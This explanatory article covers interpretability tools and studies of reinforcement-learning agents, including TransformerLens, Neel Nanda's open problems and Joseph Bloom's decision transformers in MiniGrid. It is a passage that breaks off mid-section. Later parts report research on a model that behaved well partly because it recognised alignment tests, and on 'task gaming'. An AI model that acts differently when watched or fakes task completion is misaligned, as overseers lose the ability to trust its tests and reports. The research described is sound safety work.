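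The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate every active feature. For example, an activation might consist of a "key" direction at strength 2 and a "wall ahead" direction at strength 1, at right angles to each other. With λ = 0.2, reconstructing it exactly gives a total loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.60, all from the penalty. Strengths of 1.9 and 0.9 give an error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.56, for a lower total of 0.58. Later designs change the penalty to avoid this underestimation.

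A plausible name for a feature is a hypothesis, which researchers again test by intervening. They raise or remove the feature in the activation and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. Since x̂ never equals x exactly, a careful experiment adds the reconstruction error back in, so that it measures only the effect of changing the feature.

### Fitting a policy into the library

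The early library was built for models that followed the GPT-2 design, took text as input, and had published weights. *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, written when the library included just over 40 models, describes the input as a string or an array of integers that stand for words. The outputs are logits over the vocabulary, or the loss on predicting the next word.

A decision transformer shares the GPT design, but its inputs are returns, game states and actions, and researchers usually have to train their own. The TransformerLens README lists one such project, in which Joseph Bloom, later a co-author of the library, trained decision transformers and used TransformerLens to view activations, attribute outputs and run ablations. The usual method is to keep the library's transformer layers and replace the input and output layers. The following example is for a network that reads 30 steps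 and uses vectors of 128 numbers.

1. The decision transformer's own embedding layers stay outside the library and produce an array of 90 × 128, with one row per token.
2. This array goes straight into the first layer, bypassing the embeddings for words and word positions.
3. At the 30 state positions, a new matrix of 128 × 7 turns the final residual stream into logits for seven actions.

All the hook points between steps 2 and 3 work as they do for text. The methods that refer to the output need the new 128 × 7 matrix, whose columns include u_left and u_right, because the library's own functions would otherwise look up word directions. The patching score becomes a difference between action logits.

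To study a policy trained in other software, the researcher must copy its weights into the library's matrices and check that both versions give the same logits. This only works where the architectures match. The chess transformer behind Leela needs the causal mask switched off, and the gates in GTrXL had no counterpart in the standard implementation.

A hook can also stay in place while the agent plays. In a closed-loop test, the program keeps an ablation attached, passes the resulting action to the game, and feeds the next observation back to the altered network. The library supports this with permanent hooks, which the usual clean-up between runs does not remove, but researchers have to write the game loop themselves.

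### Version 3 and the bridge

Copying every model into one implementation became the library's main bottleneck. Jonah Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new design took considerable work and any deviation from the original could introduce bugs, so support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. Larson took over as lead maintainer from Bryce Meyer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on 17 April. Its new interface, TransformerBridge, wraps a model's original code from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, instead of reimplementing it. For each design, a short adapter identifies the attention, the MLPs and other parts, and the bridge attaches the standard hook points to them.

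The release covered 48 designs and about 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen families at version 2.0. By September 2026 the repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, listed more than 15,000 models in over 140 families, including vision-language models, speech models and networks without attention. Larson had planned a tool that would draft adapters with Claude, and dozens of the new adapters list Claude Fable 5 as a co-author.

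A researcher can use the bridge to study a policy in several ways. According to the documentation of the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, `boot_native` builds a small untrained model from a configuration, which suits an agent the researcher plans to train. `boot_transformers` accepts a Hugging Face model already in memory, such as a fine-tuned language model or the language part of a robot policy. For any other network written in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning framework, the researcher can write an adapter, but the bridge also requires a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The proposal *transformerlens bridge funding* on the grants site Manifund presented support for designs outside Hugging Face as a goal from the start and promised it through a single configuration file.

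The bridge keeps a model's raw weights, so an old analysis that uses logit attribution or the logit lens will give misleading results until the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`, which applies the old folding and centring. The bridge also can't start a run from a chosen layer, which was a convenient way to feed in an agent's own vectors with the older class. A user can instead pass in dummy tokens and have a hook overwrite their embeddings. Many of the newer adapters treat the image encoder as a single unit with hook points only at its input and output, which limits what a researcher can learn about how a robot policy processes camera images.

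Numerical checks are still necessary. While adding models in mid-2026, the developers found that the bridge could leave dropout switched on after training. Dropout randomly deletes activations to make training more robust, and here it made the outputs of affected models vary from run to run. The fault, since fixed, matters for policies because many decision transformers train with dropout. In a test of compatibility mode, the logits of the language model VaultGemma shifted by as much as 9.6 even with all weight changes disabled, and the developers excluded the model from the test. A shift that large in a policy's logits could change its action, so comparing the wrapped network with the original on recorded episodes is a sensible first step.

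The older class, HookedTransformer, still runs, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. According to the project's *Contributing* guide, its acceptance tests are suspended, so changes to it go in largely untested. A study that depends on HookedTransformer is safer with a fixed version of the library. The TransformerLens migration guide describes only small changes for code that just caches activations and attaches hooks.

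### SAELens and NNsight

Meyer announced in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the project had removed its recently added sparse autoencoder class and directed users to SAELens, a separate library by Bloom. SAELens trains autoencoders, loads published ones, and helps researchers inspect their features. It works with TransformerLens and other PyTorch software, according to SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch*. The published autoencoders mostly fit particular layers of particular language models, so a new game-playing agent needs its own, trained on activations from many episodes. Those episodes limit which features the autoencoder can learn. For example, if the agent never meets a locked door, the autoencoder has no examples from which to learn a "locked door" feature.

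NNsight wraps an existing PyTorch network and lets the user write ordinary code that reads or replaces the inputs and outputs of its modules during a run, using the names in the original source. This suits policies with unusual parts, such as gates, convolutional image encoders or a value head, because nobody has to reimplement them first. However, the analysis code has to handle differences between networks. One network may call its attention module `attn` and another `self_attention`, and a network that computes its attention weights inside a fused, fast routine may never expose them as a module's output. TransformerLens hides such differences behind standard names, but it needs an adapter for each design. Since TransformerLens version 3, both libraries run a model's original code, so the choice for a policy depends mostly on whether a suitable adapter exists and whether the analysis needs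 access inside the attention heads.

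## Neel Nanda's guides to interpretability and his questions about reinforcement learning

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a library that makes experiments on a network quick to run, and much of the standard material that teaches newcomers which experiments are worth doing. His subject is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network is running. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, he compared it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. In the winter of 2022–23, he published a list of open questions about agents.

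### The teaching material

Nanda's getting-started guide lists the basics in order, with a test for each step. He advises spending at least a third of the time writing code, because an experiment on a small model takes minutes. The first test is to train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Nanda and Smith cover the background in a separate guide that starts with linear algebra, and they argue that most people wildly overestimate how much of it they need. The second test is to write GPT-2 from scratch. The third is to work through exercises on TransformerLens and induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

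The second test is probably the most useful for someone who wants to study an agent, because fitting a policy into TransformerLens is much easier after writing the layers that need replacing. Induction heads may matter too, since a decision transformer could use the same mechanism to repeat what it did the last time it was in a similar state.

The explainer and glossary is about 33,000 words long and works best as a reference. It defines the field's jargon and describes the main techniques. Nanda suggests skimming it until most of the headings mean something.

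Nanda's notebooks and videos demonstrate the techniques. One notebook applies logit attribution, ablation and activation patching to GPT-2 small as it completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The notebook adapts well to agents, with pairs of game states replacing pairs of sentences. The videos include walkthroughs of papers and a recording of Nanda reverse-engineering, in real time, a small model trained to work out its own position information.

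Callum McDougall turned much of this into exercises with solutions, now part of the ARENA course in AI safety engineering. Students write a transformer, learn TransformerLens, patch activations and use sparse autoencoders. ARENA also has a chapter on reinforcement learning, in which students build a PPO agent. A student who finishes both chapters can train a policy and analyze a transformer's internals, but still has to combine these skills. Nanda's own tutorials are about language models and leave out environments, value heads and episodes.

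### His questions about agents

The post on agents, *200 COP in MI*, is the ninth in a series called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda says at the start that his expertise is in language models, that his views on reinforcement learning are "fairly uninformed", and that he is sure he has missed relevant work.

Nanda's main question is how much agents model their environment rather than "just being a big bundle of learned heuristics". He asks whether this depends on the training method. Model-based methods let the agent predict what its actions will do, as AlphaZero does when it searches using the rules of chess. Model-free methods such as PPO only adjust the policy and its value estimates. A model-free agent might still learn to predict consequences internally, and Nanda asks whether such agents reason about their own future actions and what a circuit for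 that would look like.

He expects the training process to be especially hard to understand. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, while the value of an agent's action depends on what the agent will do next. Picking up a key is useless to an agent that can't yet open the door, so early training does little to reinforce the first step of a good plan.

Other questions come from Nanda's concern about safety. He thought human-level AI was fairly likely to involve a lot of reinforcement learning, and that training a system to find creative ways to earn reward was particularly likely to produce dangerous behaviour. He wanted to know whether agents represent goals internally, whether they simulate other agents, and what happens inside an agent that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

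### The AlphaZero and CoinRun studies

Two earlier studies of convolutional networks motivated the post. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Tom McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether AlphaZero had learned concepts that human players use. They fitted linear probes to its activations and to those of copies saved during training. AlphaZero had rediscovered many human concepts without ever seeing a human game. Many of these concepts appeared suddenly, and the researchers could compare the order in which they appeared with the history of human chess.

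Nanda calls this "extremely cool work", and it does show that a network trained only by self-play can arrive at ideas people recognise. But probes have the usual limits: they find only concepts that somebody named in advance, and they can't show that AlphaZero uses them. To get around the first limit, Nanda recommends starting with non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no list of concepts. The researcher puts the activations in a matrix A, with a row for each square of each position and a column for each channel (one of the numbers the network computes for every square), and looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

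A ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a pattern of channels that tend to be active together, and W gives the strength of each pattern on each square. With ten patterns, a person can draw ten maps of the board for any position and guess what each one marks, though these guesses still need to be tested.

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, came closer to showing what an agent uses to make decisions. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and saw only the pixels. They grouped the channels of one layer with the same kind of factorisation, then split the network's value estimate into contributions from each group at each place on the screen. This showed, for instance, that an approaching enemy lowered the estimate. When they edited the weights so that the network no longer responded to one kind of hazard, the agent failed more often because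 of that hazard. This is much stronger evidence that the agent used those features than a visualisation alone.

CoinRun later became a standard example of a misgeneralised goal. In training, the coin always sat at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random place, the agent ignored it and ran to the end as before, dodging obstacles competently. The training levels could not have revealed this, because getting the coin and getting to the end required the same actions there. Nanda asks whether someone could have predicted this failure by looking inside the network.

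### Advice for a first agent

Most of Nanda's advice is about keeping the first project small. He suggests an environment with a limited set of distinct states and actions, where the agent can see everything it needs at each step. Such states are easy to reason about and edit. He says the task should still require some reasoning. He thinks Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, may be too simple to be interesting, and a task the agent can solve by memorising a fixed series of moves probably is too simple.

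Nanda recommends training the smallest network that works, which may be much smaller than the one in the original paper. He guesses that a small transformer will be easiest, because its sequence structure may suit step-by-step logic and its attention weights show where information moves. He holds this view weakly. Small networks may pack more features into each neuron. In his experience, small language models were easier to understand than large ones, but small image models were harder.

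The most practical tip is to find two nearly identical inputs that lead to importantly different actions, and to use them for activation patching. Both should be states the agent could really encounter. If keys only ever appear in corners during training, a key in the middle of the room may change the action only because the agent has never seen one there.

Nanda also divides a network into three parts by analogy with a nervous system. "Sensory neurons" turn raw input into useful facts, a middle part works out what to do, and "motor neurons" turn the decision into output. In Pong, the first part would turn pixels into the ball's position and speed, the middle part might calculate where the ball will cross the paddle's line, and the last would choose a key press. He warns that the parts often share layers. The division also helps in choosing a task. For example, if a grid world supplies objects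 as tokens, most of the sensing is already done, so the network can be small and mostly devoted to decision-making.

Nanda advises researchers studying training to fix the random seed, save many copies of the network during training, and understand the final network first. He expects them to run into many tangents and suggests setting a time limit on following them. He doubts that reinforcement learning makes a good first project for a newcomer to the field.

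### The 21 problems

Nanda rates problems from A, the easiest, to D, and warns that a B problem in reinforcement learning is probably harder than a B elsewhere in the series.

| Problems | Rating | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1–8.4 | B–D | Repeat parts of the AlphaZero study on Leela Chess Zero, a Go program and a small home-made agent; find out how Leela computes a feature |
| 8.5–8.7 | B–C | Explain agents with misgeneralised goals, including two tiny grid-world networks and CoinRun |
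| 8.8 | B–C | Apply transformer-circuit techniques to a decision transformer |
| 8.9 | B–C | Train and interpret a small algorithm distillation model |
| 8.10–8.13 | C–D | Study language models trained on human feedback: a full model, circuits for long-term planning, the reward model, and a toy version |
| 8.14 | C | Look for planning in a small agent that had no planning built in, following Guez and colleagues |
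| 8.15–8.18 | B–D | Interpret a small agent trained with policy gradients on a grid world, a standard benchmark task or an Atari game, then try Q-learning |
| 8.19 | B–D | Train a second network to copy an agent's logits, and interpret the copy |
| 8.20 | B–D | Follow an agent that is already partly understood back through its training |
| 8.21 | A–D | Choose any other reinforcement learning paper and investigate its agent |

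For the decision transformer, Nanda suggests starting with a one-layer network on a toy problem, such as the shortest-path task from Chen and colleagues' introduction. He then suggests retraining on their easiest tasks with one or two layers, since their own networks have only three. A reader replied that one layer is enough to learn the simulated hopping task, and shared code that saves the trained networks. The reader also suggested investigating why decision transformers respond well to unusually high targets in the Atari game Seaquest.

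The shortest-path task shows why Nanda advises thinking beforehand about what the network might learn. If the graph and the goal are fixed, a good move depends only on the current node and the return-to-go. For 20 nodes and returns from −1 to −10, that is a table of at most 200 entries, which a small network could memorise. The obvious pair of inputs to compare is the same node with two different targets, say −2 and −6, where the first requires a direct route and the second allows a detour. If patching the return token switches the move, the network is using the target, though it may still be using a memorised table. The researcher could test for memorisation by leaving some combinations of node and return out of the training data and checking whether the network handles them correctly.

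Decision transformers are the easiest agents to study with transformer tools, but studying them can't answer most of Nanda's questions about learning because they never explore. Those questions, which cover what he most wanted to understand about reinforcement learning, need the agents of problems 8.15 to 8.18, which gather their own experience.

Problem 8.19 rests on Nanda's suspicion that this kind of training leaves behind "vestigial organs", circuits that helped early on but that the agent no longer needs. A second network trained only to reproduce the finished agent's logits would not need these circuits, so it might be cleaner. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether he had seen such leftovers, Nanda said he knew of no concrete example but would be very surprised if they didn't exist. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, so Nanda also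 asks whether the copy's circuits turn up in the original.

Nanda's advice on method applies well to agents, particularly the use of paired inputs and small networks. Its main omission is the closed-loop test, in which the altered agent keeps acting in its environment. Hilton and colleagues had already used this test. Patching one decision shows what affects that decision, but a goal such as reaching the end of a level shows up over many steps, and an altered agent soon reaches states that the original never saw. If the game involves chance, the researcher also has to run many episodes, or give both agents the same random events, before attributing a difference to the alteration. Nanda's preference for fully observed tasks also excludes agents that must remember something. Researchers have since worked on several of the 21 problems, and some chose tasks that need memory.

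### How his advice has changed

In September 2025 Nanda updated his getting-started guide under the title *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*. He now recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He lists activation patching, probes and the use of ready-made sparse autoencoders as essential, and logit attribution as now only nice to have. He had also praised probes that summer, telling 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to this simple and boring technique because it works.

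He also lists fads that newcomers should avoid. One is interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, as he did in some of his best-known work. He thinks the field has established that such models are sometimes interpretable, and doubts that further findings will generalise to real models. Another is finding the circuit behind a behaviour and stopping there, because he thinks circuit work should now also teach us something deeper about the model.

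Both criticisms would apply to a grid-world project that ended with a diagram of the agent's attention heads. Nanda still recommends small projects for learning, so problem 8.8 remains a reasonable exercise, though it is less likely to count as a contribution than it was in 2023.

The larger change is in what Nanda thinks interpretability can achieve. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability dates to mid-2024. By the time of the 2025 guide, he considered fully reverse-engineering a model "basically doomed". He believes that models have some understandable high-level structure, which drives the important actions, and a very long tail of niche heuristics. This comes close to answering his question of 2022–23, because it suggests that an agent could have both a model of its world and a bundle of heuristics. His evidence,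 however, comes mostly from language models.

His team set out the new approach in December 2025 in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The researchers write that most existing techniques work poorly on agentic behaviour, complex environments and long chains of thought. They want each project to have a "proxy task", an objective test of whether the researcher has understood anything, and to start with the simplest methods. Their example is an audit of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations linked to that recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. A direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did no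 better.

Google DeepMind also counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, and problem 8.7 already has that form. A researcher who claims to understand the CoinRun agent should be able to predict where it will run before anyone moves the coin. For this reason, the problems about misgeneralised goals have probably stayed the most relevant of the 21.

Nanda's view had not softened by October 2026. That month, Nick Cammarata, one of Hilton's co-authors on the CoinRun study, argued that most neurons in a large language model have one main function. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda told reporters that a neuron with a clear meaning could still play an unexpected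 part in combination with others.

The agents that now interest Nanda are mostly language models that carry out tasks. The 2026 posts listed with *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* on LessWrong include one on "task gaming", in which a model takes actions that look like completing a task without doing so. The post proposes task gaming as a real misaligned tendency that researchers can study in current models. Other posts test tools that translate a model's activations into words. One of these posts uses a benchmark of 3,356 questions about the intermediate steps of a model's computation.

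## A one-layer decision transformer that avoids obstacles

Nanda suggested in a list of open problems that researchers apply transformer-circuit techniques to a decision transformer, starting with a one-layer network on a toy task. Joseph Bloom did almost exactly that in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), his final project for the ARENA course. The researcher Paul Colognese suggested the subject and wrote the first project description, and Nanda's endorsement of an early plan helped persuade Bloom to start. The agent moves around a small room, and its network is simple enough that a reader can check parts of its decisions with a calculator.

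### The task and the recorded episodes

The room comes from MiniGrid, a Python package of simple grid worlds. In its Dynamic Obstacles task, the agent has to reach a green square in the corner while blue balls move about at random. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the task's official page, gives the reward for reaching the goal as

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

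An agent that runs out of time gets 0, and one that hits a ball gets −1 and ends the episode. In Bloom's version, walking into a wall also gives a reward of −1. Bloom cut episodes off at 300 steps. If the reward formula uses the same limit, a 30-step success earns 0.91, a 200-step success earns 0.40, and every success earns at least 0.10. The only reward comes at the end, so the return-to-go stays the same throughout an episode.

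The agent sees a 7 × 7 block of squares, with itself in the middle of the near edge. MiniGrid describes each square with three whole numbers, which give the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open. Each observation therefore has 147 numbers. The third number is always 0 because the room has no doors.

To get training data, Bloom saved the episodes from training an agent with PPO until it solved the task well. This was quicker than building agents of several skill levels. The episodes include both failures and successes, but far more have returns near 0.8 than near 0.3.

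### A network with few nonlinear steps

Bloom trained decision transformers with 0, 1 or 2 layers, vectors of 32, 64 or 128 numbers, 2 or 4 attention heads, and a context of 1, 3 or 9 time steps. The model that performed most reliably had one layer, two heads, vectors of 128 numbers and a context of a single step. The balls move at random, so their past positions are little help in predicting where they will go next. The PPO agent that generated the training data also responded only to its latest observation, according to the documentation of Bloom's code library, which is also called *Decision Transformer Interpretability*.

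The chosen network bases each action on two tokens. The return token is the target return multiplied by a learned vector, and the state token is the 147 observation numbers multiplied by a learned matrix. The network adds the usual time vector to both and computes the action logits from the state token. The target can therefore affect the action only if an attention head copies information from the return token to the state token. That information can change the logits directly or through the MLP, which runs after the heads.

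The original decision transformer passes its embeddings through tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and it uses layer normalisation. Bloom removed both. With tanh, the effect of one square on the embedding would depend on the contents of all the others. With layer normalisation, removing one component would rescale the rest. Without them, the preference for one action over another is a plain sum:

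logit(forward) − logit(right) = state embedding + time embedding + head 0 + head 1 + MLP

Each term is one component's logit attribution along the forward-minus-right vector, u_forward − u_right. The state embedding's term splits further into one number per input. The only remaining nonlinearities are the softmax inside the attention heads and the MLP's nonlinear function. This makes the analysis simpler than it would be for an ordinary decision transformer, so success here is weaker evidence that the methods will work on ordinary ones.

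Bloom mostly used this forward-minus-right difference and omitted the third action, left. The logits for left and right rise and fall together in this network, so leaving it out loses little information.

### Three targets, three behaviours

The highest of the three targets that Bloom studied most closely is 0.90, because an agent that loses reward with every step can't earn the full 1.

| Target return | Walks into walls | Walks into balls | Steps onto the goal |
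|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | no | yes | no |
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 0.90 | no | no | yes |

An agent with a target of −1 could achieve it at once by walking into the nearest wall, but this one hits balls instead.

Bloom then ran 500 episodes at each of a range of target returns and plotted the agent's actual returns against the targets. A perfectly calibrated agent would produce a straight diagonal line, but this one produced an S-shaped curve that matched the diagonal at −1, at 0 and near 1, and strayed from it in between. When the target was about 0.3, the agent tended to earn closer to 0.8.

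Bloom argues that the network is still good enough to analyse. Returns between −1 and 0 never occur in the data, so the curve there means little. Targets between 0 and 1 require precise timing. By the formula above, a return of 0.55 means reaching the goal on step 150 of 300, with balls getting in the way at random. Alex Turner, a researcher who was then supervising work on maze-solving networks, doubted that chance was the problem. In the comments under *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, he argued that even if the agent might not arrive on exactly the 14th step, it should be able to arrive between the 10th and the 18th and so get the average right. Bloom agreed that this might hold with unlimited data. However, the data has few low positive returns, and arriving at the wrong time probably adds little to the training loss compared with failing outright. In practice, the target mostly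 selects among three behaviours instead of adjusting the return smoothly.

### Removing one component at a time

Bloom applied mean ablation to each head and then to the MLP, and zero ablation gave similar results. These three cases show the clearest effects:

| Component removed | Situation | Target | Probability of "forward" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Facing the goal from above | −1 | about 0 | 0.48 |
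| Head 1 | Facing a ball | 0.90 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | Facing the goal from the left | −1 | about 0 | 0.88 |

Head 0 seems to keep the agent off the goal when it should not succeed, and head 1 seems to keep it from hitting balls when it should succeed. The MLP mostly amplifies the two heads. When Bloom removed either head, the MLP's contribution against going forward also shrank, so a head's full effect is larger than its direct contribution to the logits.

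Head 0 has the weakest effect of the three. After it was removed, the agent still turned left with probability 0.28 and right with probability 0.24. "Forward" was therefore only twice as likely as "right", a logit difference of about 0.69 (ln 2).

The agent relied on different components to avoid the goal depending on the direction it came from. The goal sits in the bottom right corner, so an agent arriving from above has a wall on its left, and one arriving from the left has a wall on its right. These views look quite different in the 147 numbers, so the network may never have needed a single rule for "goal ahead". The data may also have contained many more arrivals from above. Bloom suspects that the PPO agent first succeeded by going clockwise round the room, which brings it to the goal from above, and that this habit then dominated the recorded episodes.

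The ablations cover single moments in games that Bloom selected, so they don't show how often an agent without head 1 would hit a ball over a whole episode. A closed-loop test would have measured this, and the calibration runs already had most of the setup for it. It is also unclear at what target the agent stops avoiding balls. In the table of behaviours it already avoids them at a target of 0, but in discussing head 1 Bloom puts the threshold at about 0.2 to 0.3.

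### The arithmetic of the square ahead

Walls need no help from the heads, because the state embedding deals with them before any attention takes place. Bloom took the inner product of each input's embedding vector with the forward-minus-right vector. For the square directly in front of the agent, the result was 0.27 for the object number and −0.742 for the colour number, so that square contributes

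push towards forward = 0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code

Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists MiniGrid's object codes as 1 for an empty square, 2 for a wall, 6 for a ball and 8 for the goal. The colour codes are 1 for green, 2 for blue and 5 for grey, and empty squares have colour 0.

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Calculation | Push towards forward |
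|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 | 0.27 |
| Grey wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 | −3.17 |
| Blue ball | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 | 0.14 |
| Green goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 | 1.42 |

The agent avoids walls mainly because they are grey, and grey has the highest colour number. This effect is the same whatever the target return, which probably explains why the agent doesn't simply walk into a wall to get a return of −1. MiniGrid numbers red 0, so a red wall would contribute 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, and the embedding would slightly favour walking into it. Bloom planned to change the colours of the balls and the goal in later environments and to move the goal around, so that networks would have to learn better concepts.

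The value for a ball is close to zero. The agent should hit a ball at one target and avoid it at another, but the state embedding doesn't depend on the target, so a neutral value lets the heads determine the action. The right action toward the goal also depends on the target, but there the embedding favors moving toward it, and head 0 and the MLP have to counteract this at low targets.

Bloom's early agents avoided the goal as well as the balls because of how objects are numbered. The numbers are labels, but a linear layer treats them as quantities, so it treats a ball (6) as three-quarters of a goal (8). If the weight on the object number is −1, a ball contributes −6 and the goal −8, so a network that learns to avoid balls from this number alone will avoid the goal even more strongly. The network can use the colour number to tell them apart, but to learn this it needs enough examples of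 agents stepping onto the goal, and each successful episode contains only one. Bloom fixed the problem by showing the final steps of episodes more often during training.

The usual way to avoid such accidents is one-hot encoding, which gives every possible object and colour its own input that is either 0 or 1. Bloom switched to it for a later study, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, which uses 20 such inputs per square, or 980 in all. Bloom also told a reader that the obstacle results were mostly similar, and a little easier to interpret, when repeated with a better encoding.

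The table covers only two of the 147 inputs. Many other weights are large enough to matter, and the agent seems to use the positions of walls elsewhere in its view. The weights on the door numbers are around 10⁻³⁸. Those inputs are always 0, so training changed their weights only through weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights.

### How head 1 stops the agent at a ball

Suppose the target is 0.90 and there is a ball directly ahead. At the state token's position, head 1 uses the QK matrix to divide its attention between the return token and the state token. Bloom found that, in the score for attention to the return token, the object number of the square ahead has a weight of −0.244 and its colour number has a weight of −0.217. An empty square therefore adds −0.24 to the score, a wall −1.57, a ball −1.90 and the goal −2.17. Anything other than an empty square shifts the head's attention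 from the return token to the state token.

That shift discourages the agent from going forward in two ways. First, the return token's vector points towards "forward", with an inner product of about 1.13 with the forward-minus-right vector for each unit of return, so less attention to the return weakens this push. Second, the head copies more from the state token, and its OV matrix turns that information into a push against going forward. For the square ahead, the OV weights on the "forward" logit are −0.864 for the object number and 0.168 for the colour number. A ball therefore contributes −0.864 × 6 + 0.168 × 2 = −4.85 and an empty square −0.86, before the head applies its attention weight. The MLP then amplifies the result enough to overcome the state embedding, which usually favours going forward when there is no wall ahead.

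The same weights may explain why the behaviour changes with the target. The return token is the target times a fixed vector, so the scores above should scale with the target and change sign when it is negative. At −1, a ball ahead would make the head attend more to the return and less to the state, so it would pass on less of the −4.85. This fits Bloom's finding that head 1 blocks the agent at positive targets but does not push it into balls at −1.

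The circuit is a good explanation of why the agent stops at a ball, and the ablation supports it, since the agent walks into the ball without head 1. However, the figure of 1.13 describes the return token before the head's OV matrix transforms it, so the actual effect could differ. A bigger problem is that the circuit doesn't fully explain why the agent steps onto the goal at 0.90. The goal's object number is higher than a ball's, so the same OV calculation gives −6.74, an even stronger push against going forward. Bloom also notes that these weights act against the goal. The state embedding favours the goal over a ball by only 1.28, so something else must make up the difference, perhaps the walls around the corner or the MLP.

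### Limits and readers' questions

Bloom describes the results as a proof of concept and "practice", not rigorous evidence. The analysis relied on playing the game and examining individual situations, so it could easily have missed cases that contradict it. Bloom also adjusted the settings to make the network as interpretable as possible, and kept training long after the loss had stopped falling so that weight decay would favour a general solution over a memorised one. The network appears to have played well long before it was interpretable, so someone who stopped training when performance levelled off, as most people would, might have found a messier network with the same scores.

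The room makes some of the network hard to explain. The goal is always green and in the same corner, and walls always stand next to other walls, so the network can recognise a situation from many different cues. Bloom connects this to a hypothesis from Hilton and colleagues' study of the CoinRun agent, that interpretable features tend to arise only when the training data is diverse enough. A goal that moved and changed colour would remove most of these cues.

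Turner and Bloom were both surprised at how cleanly the ablations separated the behaviours, and Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger networks. He thought excluded loss, the rise in a network's loss when a researcher removes only the proposed mechanism, could be one way to measure the separation. Another reader asked whether the agent at −1 was just the successful agent with a bias towards turning left. Bloom replied that its behaviour was different in kind, as the table of behaviours shows.

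The most useful criticism came from a reader named Victor, who suggested training several agents of different quality and mixing their episodes, so that the researcher knows exactly what the network is imitating. He had tried this on Frozen Lake, a simple grid game, with a mixture of a trained agent's moves and random ones. His network learned to copy the trained agent at a target of 1 and to choose evenly among the actions at a target of 0. Bloom agreed that this was the better method in the long run. Episodes saved during PPO training come from an agent that keeps changing, so it is hard to tell whether an odd behavior, such as going clockwise, comes from the decision transformer or from the agent it learned from.

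Victor also raised the puzzle of why decision transformers do well in Seaquest with targets above those in their training data. One of Bloom's earlier networks had seemed to do something similar, but Bloom suspected a coincidence. The network might have learned a relation between target and behaviour that happened to continue sensibly beyond the data.

### The app and the code library

Bloom studied the network with a web app built for the project and modelled on the interactive approach of the CoinRun study. The user moves the agent with the keyboard, and the app shows the network's preferred actions and internal activations at every step. The user can also change the target return and see which components respond. Moving the agent by hand makes it easy to put it in positions it would normally avoid, such as facing a ball with a target return of 0.90. The app helps form hypotheses quickly,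 but because a person chooses the moves, the network's errors don't accumulate as they would in a closed-loop test.

According to the documentation of *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, the study's code includes one script that trains a PPO agent and saves its episodes to a file, and another that trains a decision transformer on that file and measures its calibration. The example command for the obstacle task uses an 8 × 8 grid, 5,000 training epochs and a network of the same shape as the study's, with 256 MLP neurons. Bloom adapted the original decision transformer code to work with MiniGrid and TransformerLens, so the usual caching and hooks are available. The library depends on MiniGrid 2.1.0 and an old branch of TransformerLens.

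The documentation also lists plans for tasks that need memory and for causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. A more recent toolkit, sadhumitha-s's *DT-Circuits* (2026), also combines TransformerLens with MiniGrid. It adds activation patching and sparse autoencoders, and lets the user remove a head and watch the altered agent continue playing.

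## MemoryDT, a decision transformer that must remember an object

The obstacle-avoiding agent chose each action from its latest view alone, but Bloom's next network, MemoryDT, needs memory to succeed. It plays MiniGrid's Memory task, in which the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and then must choose the matching object from two. Bloom described the network and its behavior in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. Jay Bailey then joined the project, and in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) found a direction in the network's embeddings that represents the remembered object. They used it to work out which extra objects would trick the network.

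### A task that comes down to XOR

The agent starts at one end of the corridor with a key or a ball directly to its left. Bloom calls this object the instruction. At the far end are two targets, a key on one side and a ball on the other. The best route is four steps forward, a turn towards the target that matches the instruction and one more step, which ends the episode with a positive reward. Going to the wrong target or running out of time ends the episode with a reward of 0.

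Only the instruction and the layout of the targets vary between episodes. Let A be 1 when the instruction is a key and 0 when it is a ball. Let B be 1 when the ball is the left target and 0 when the key is.

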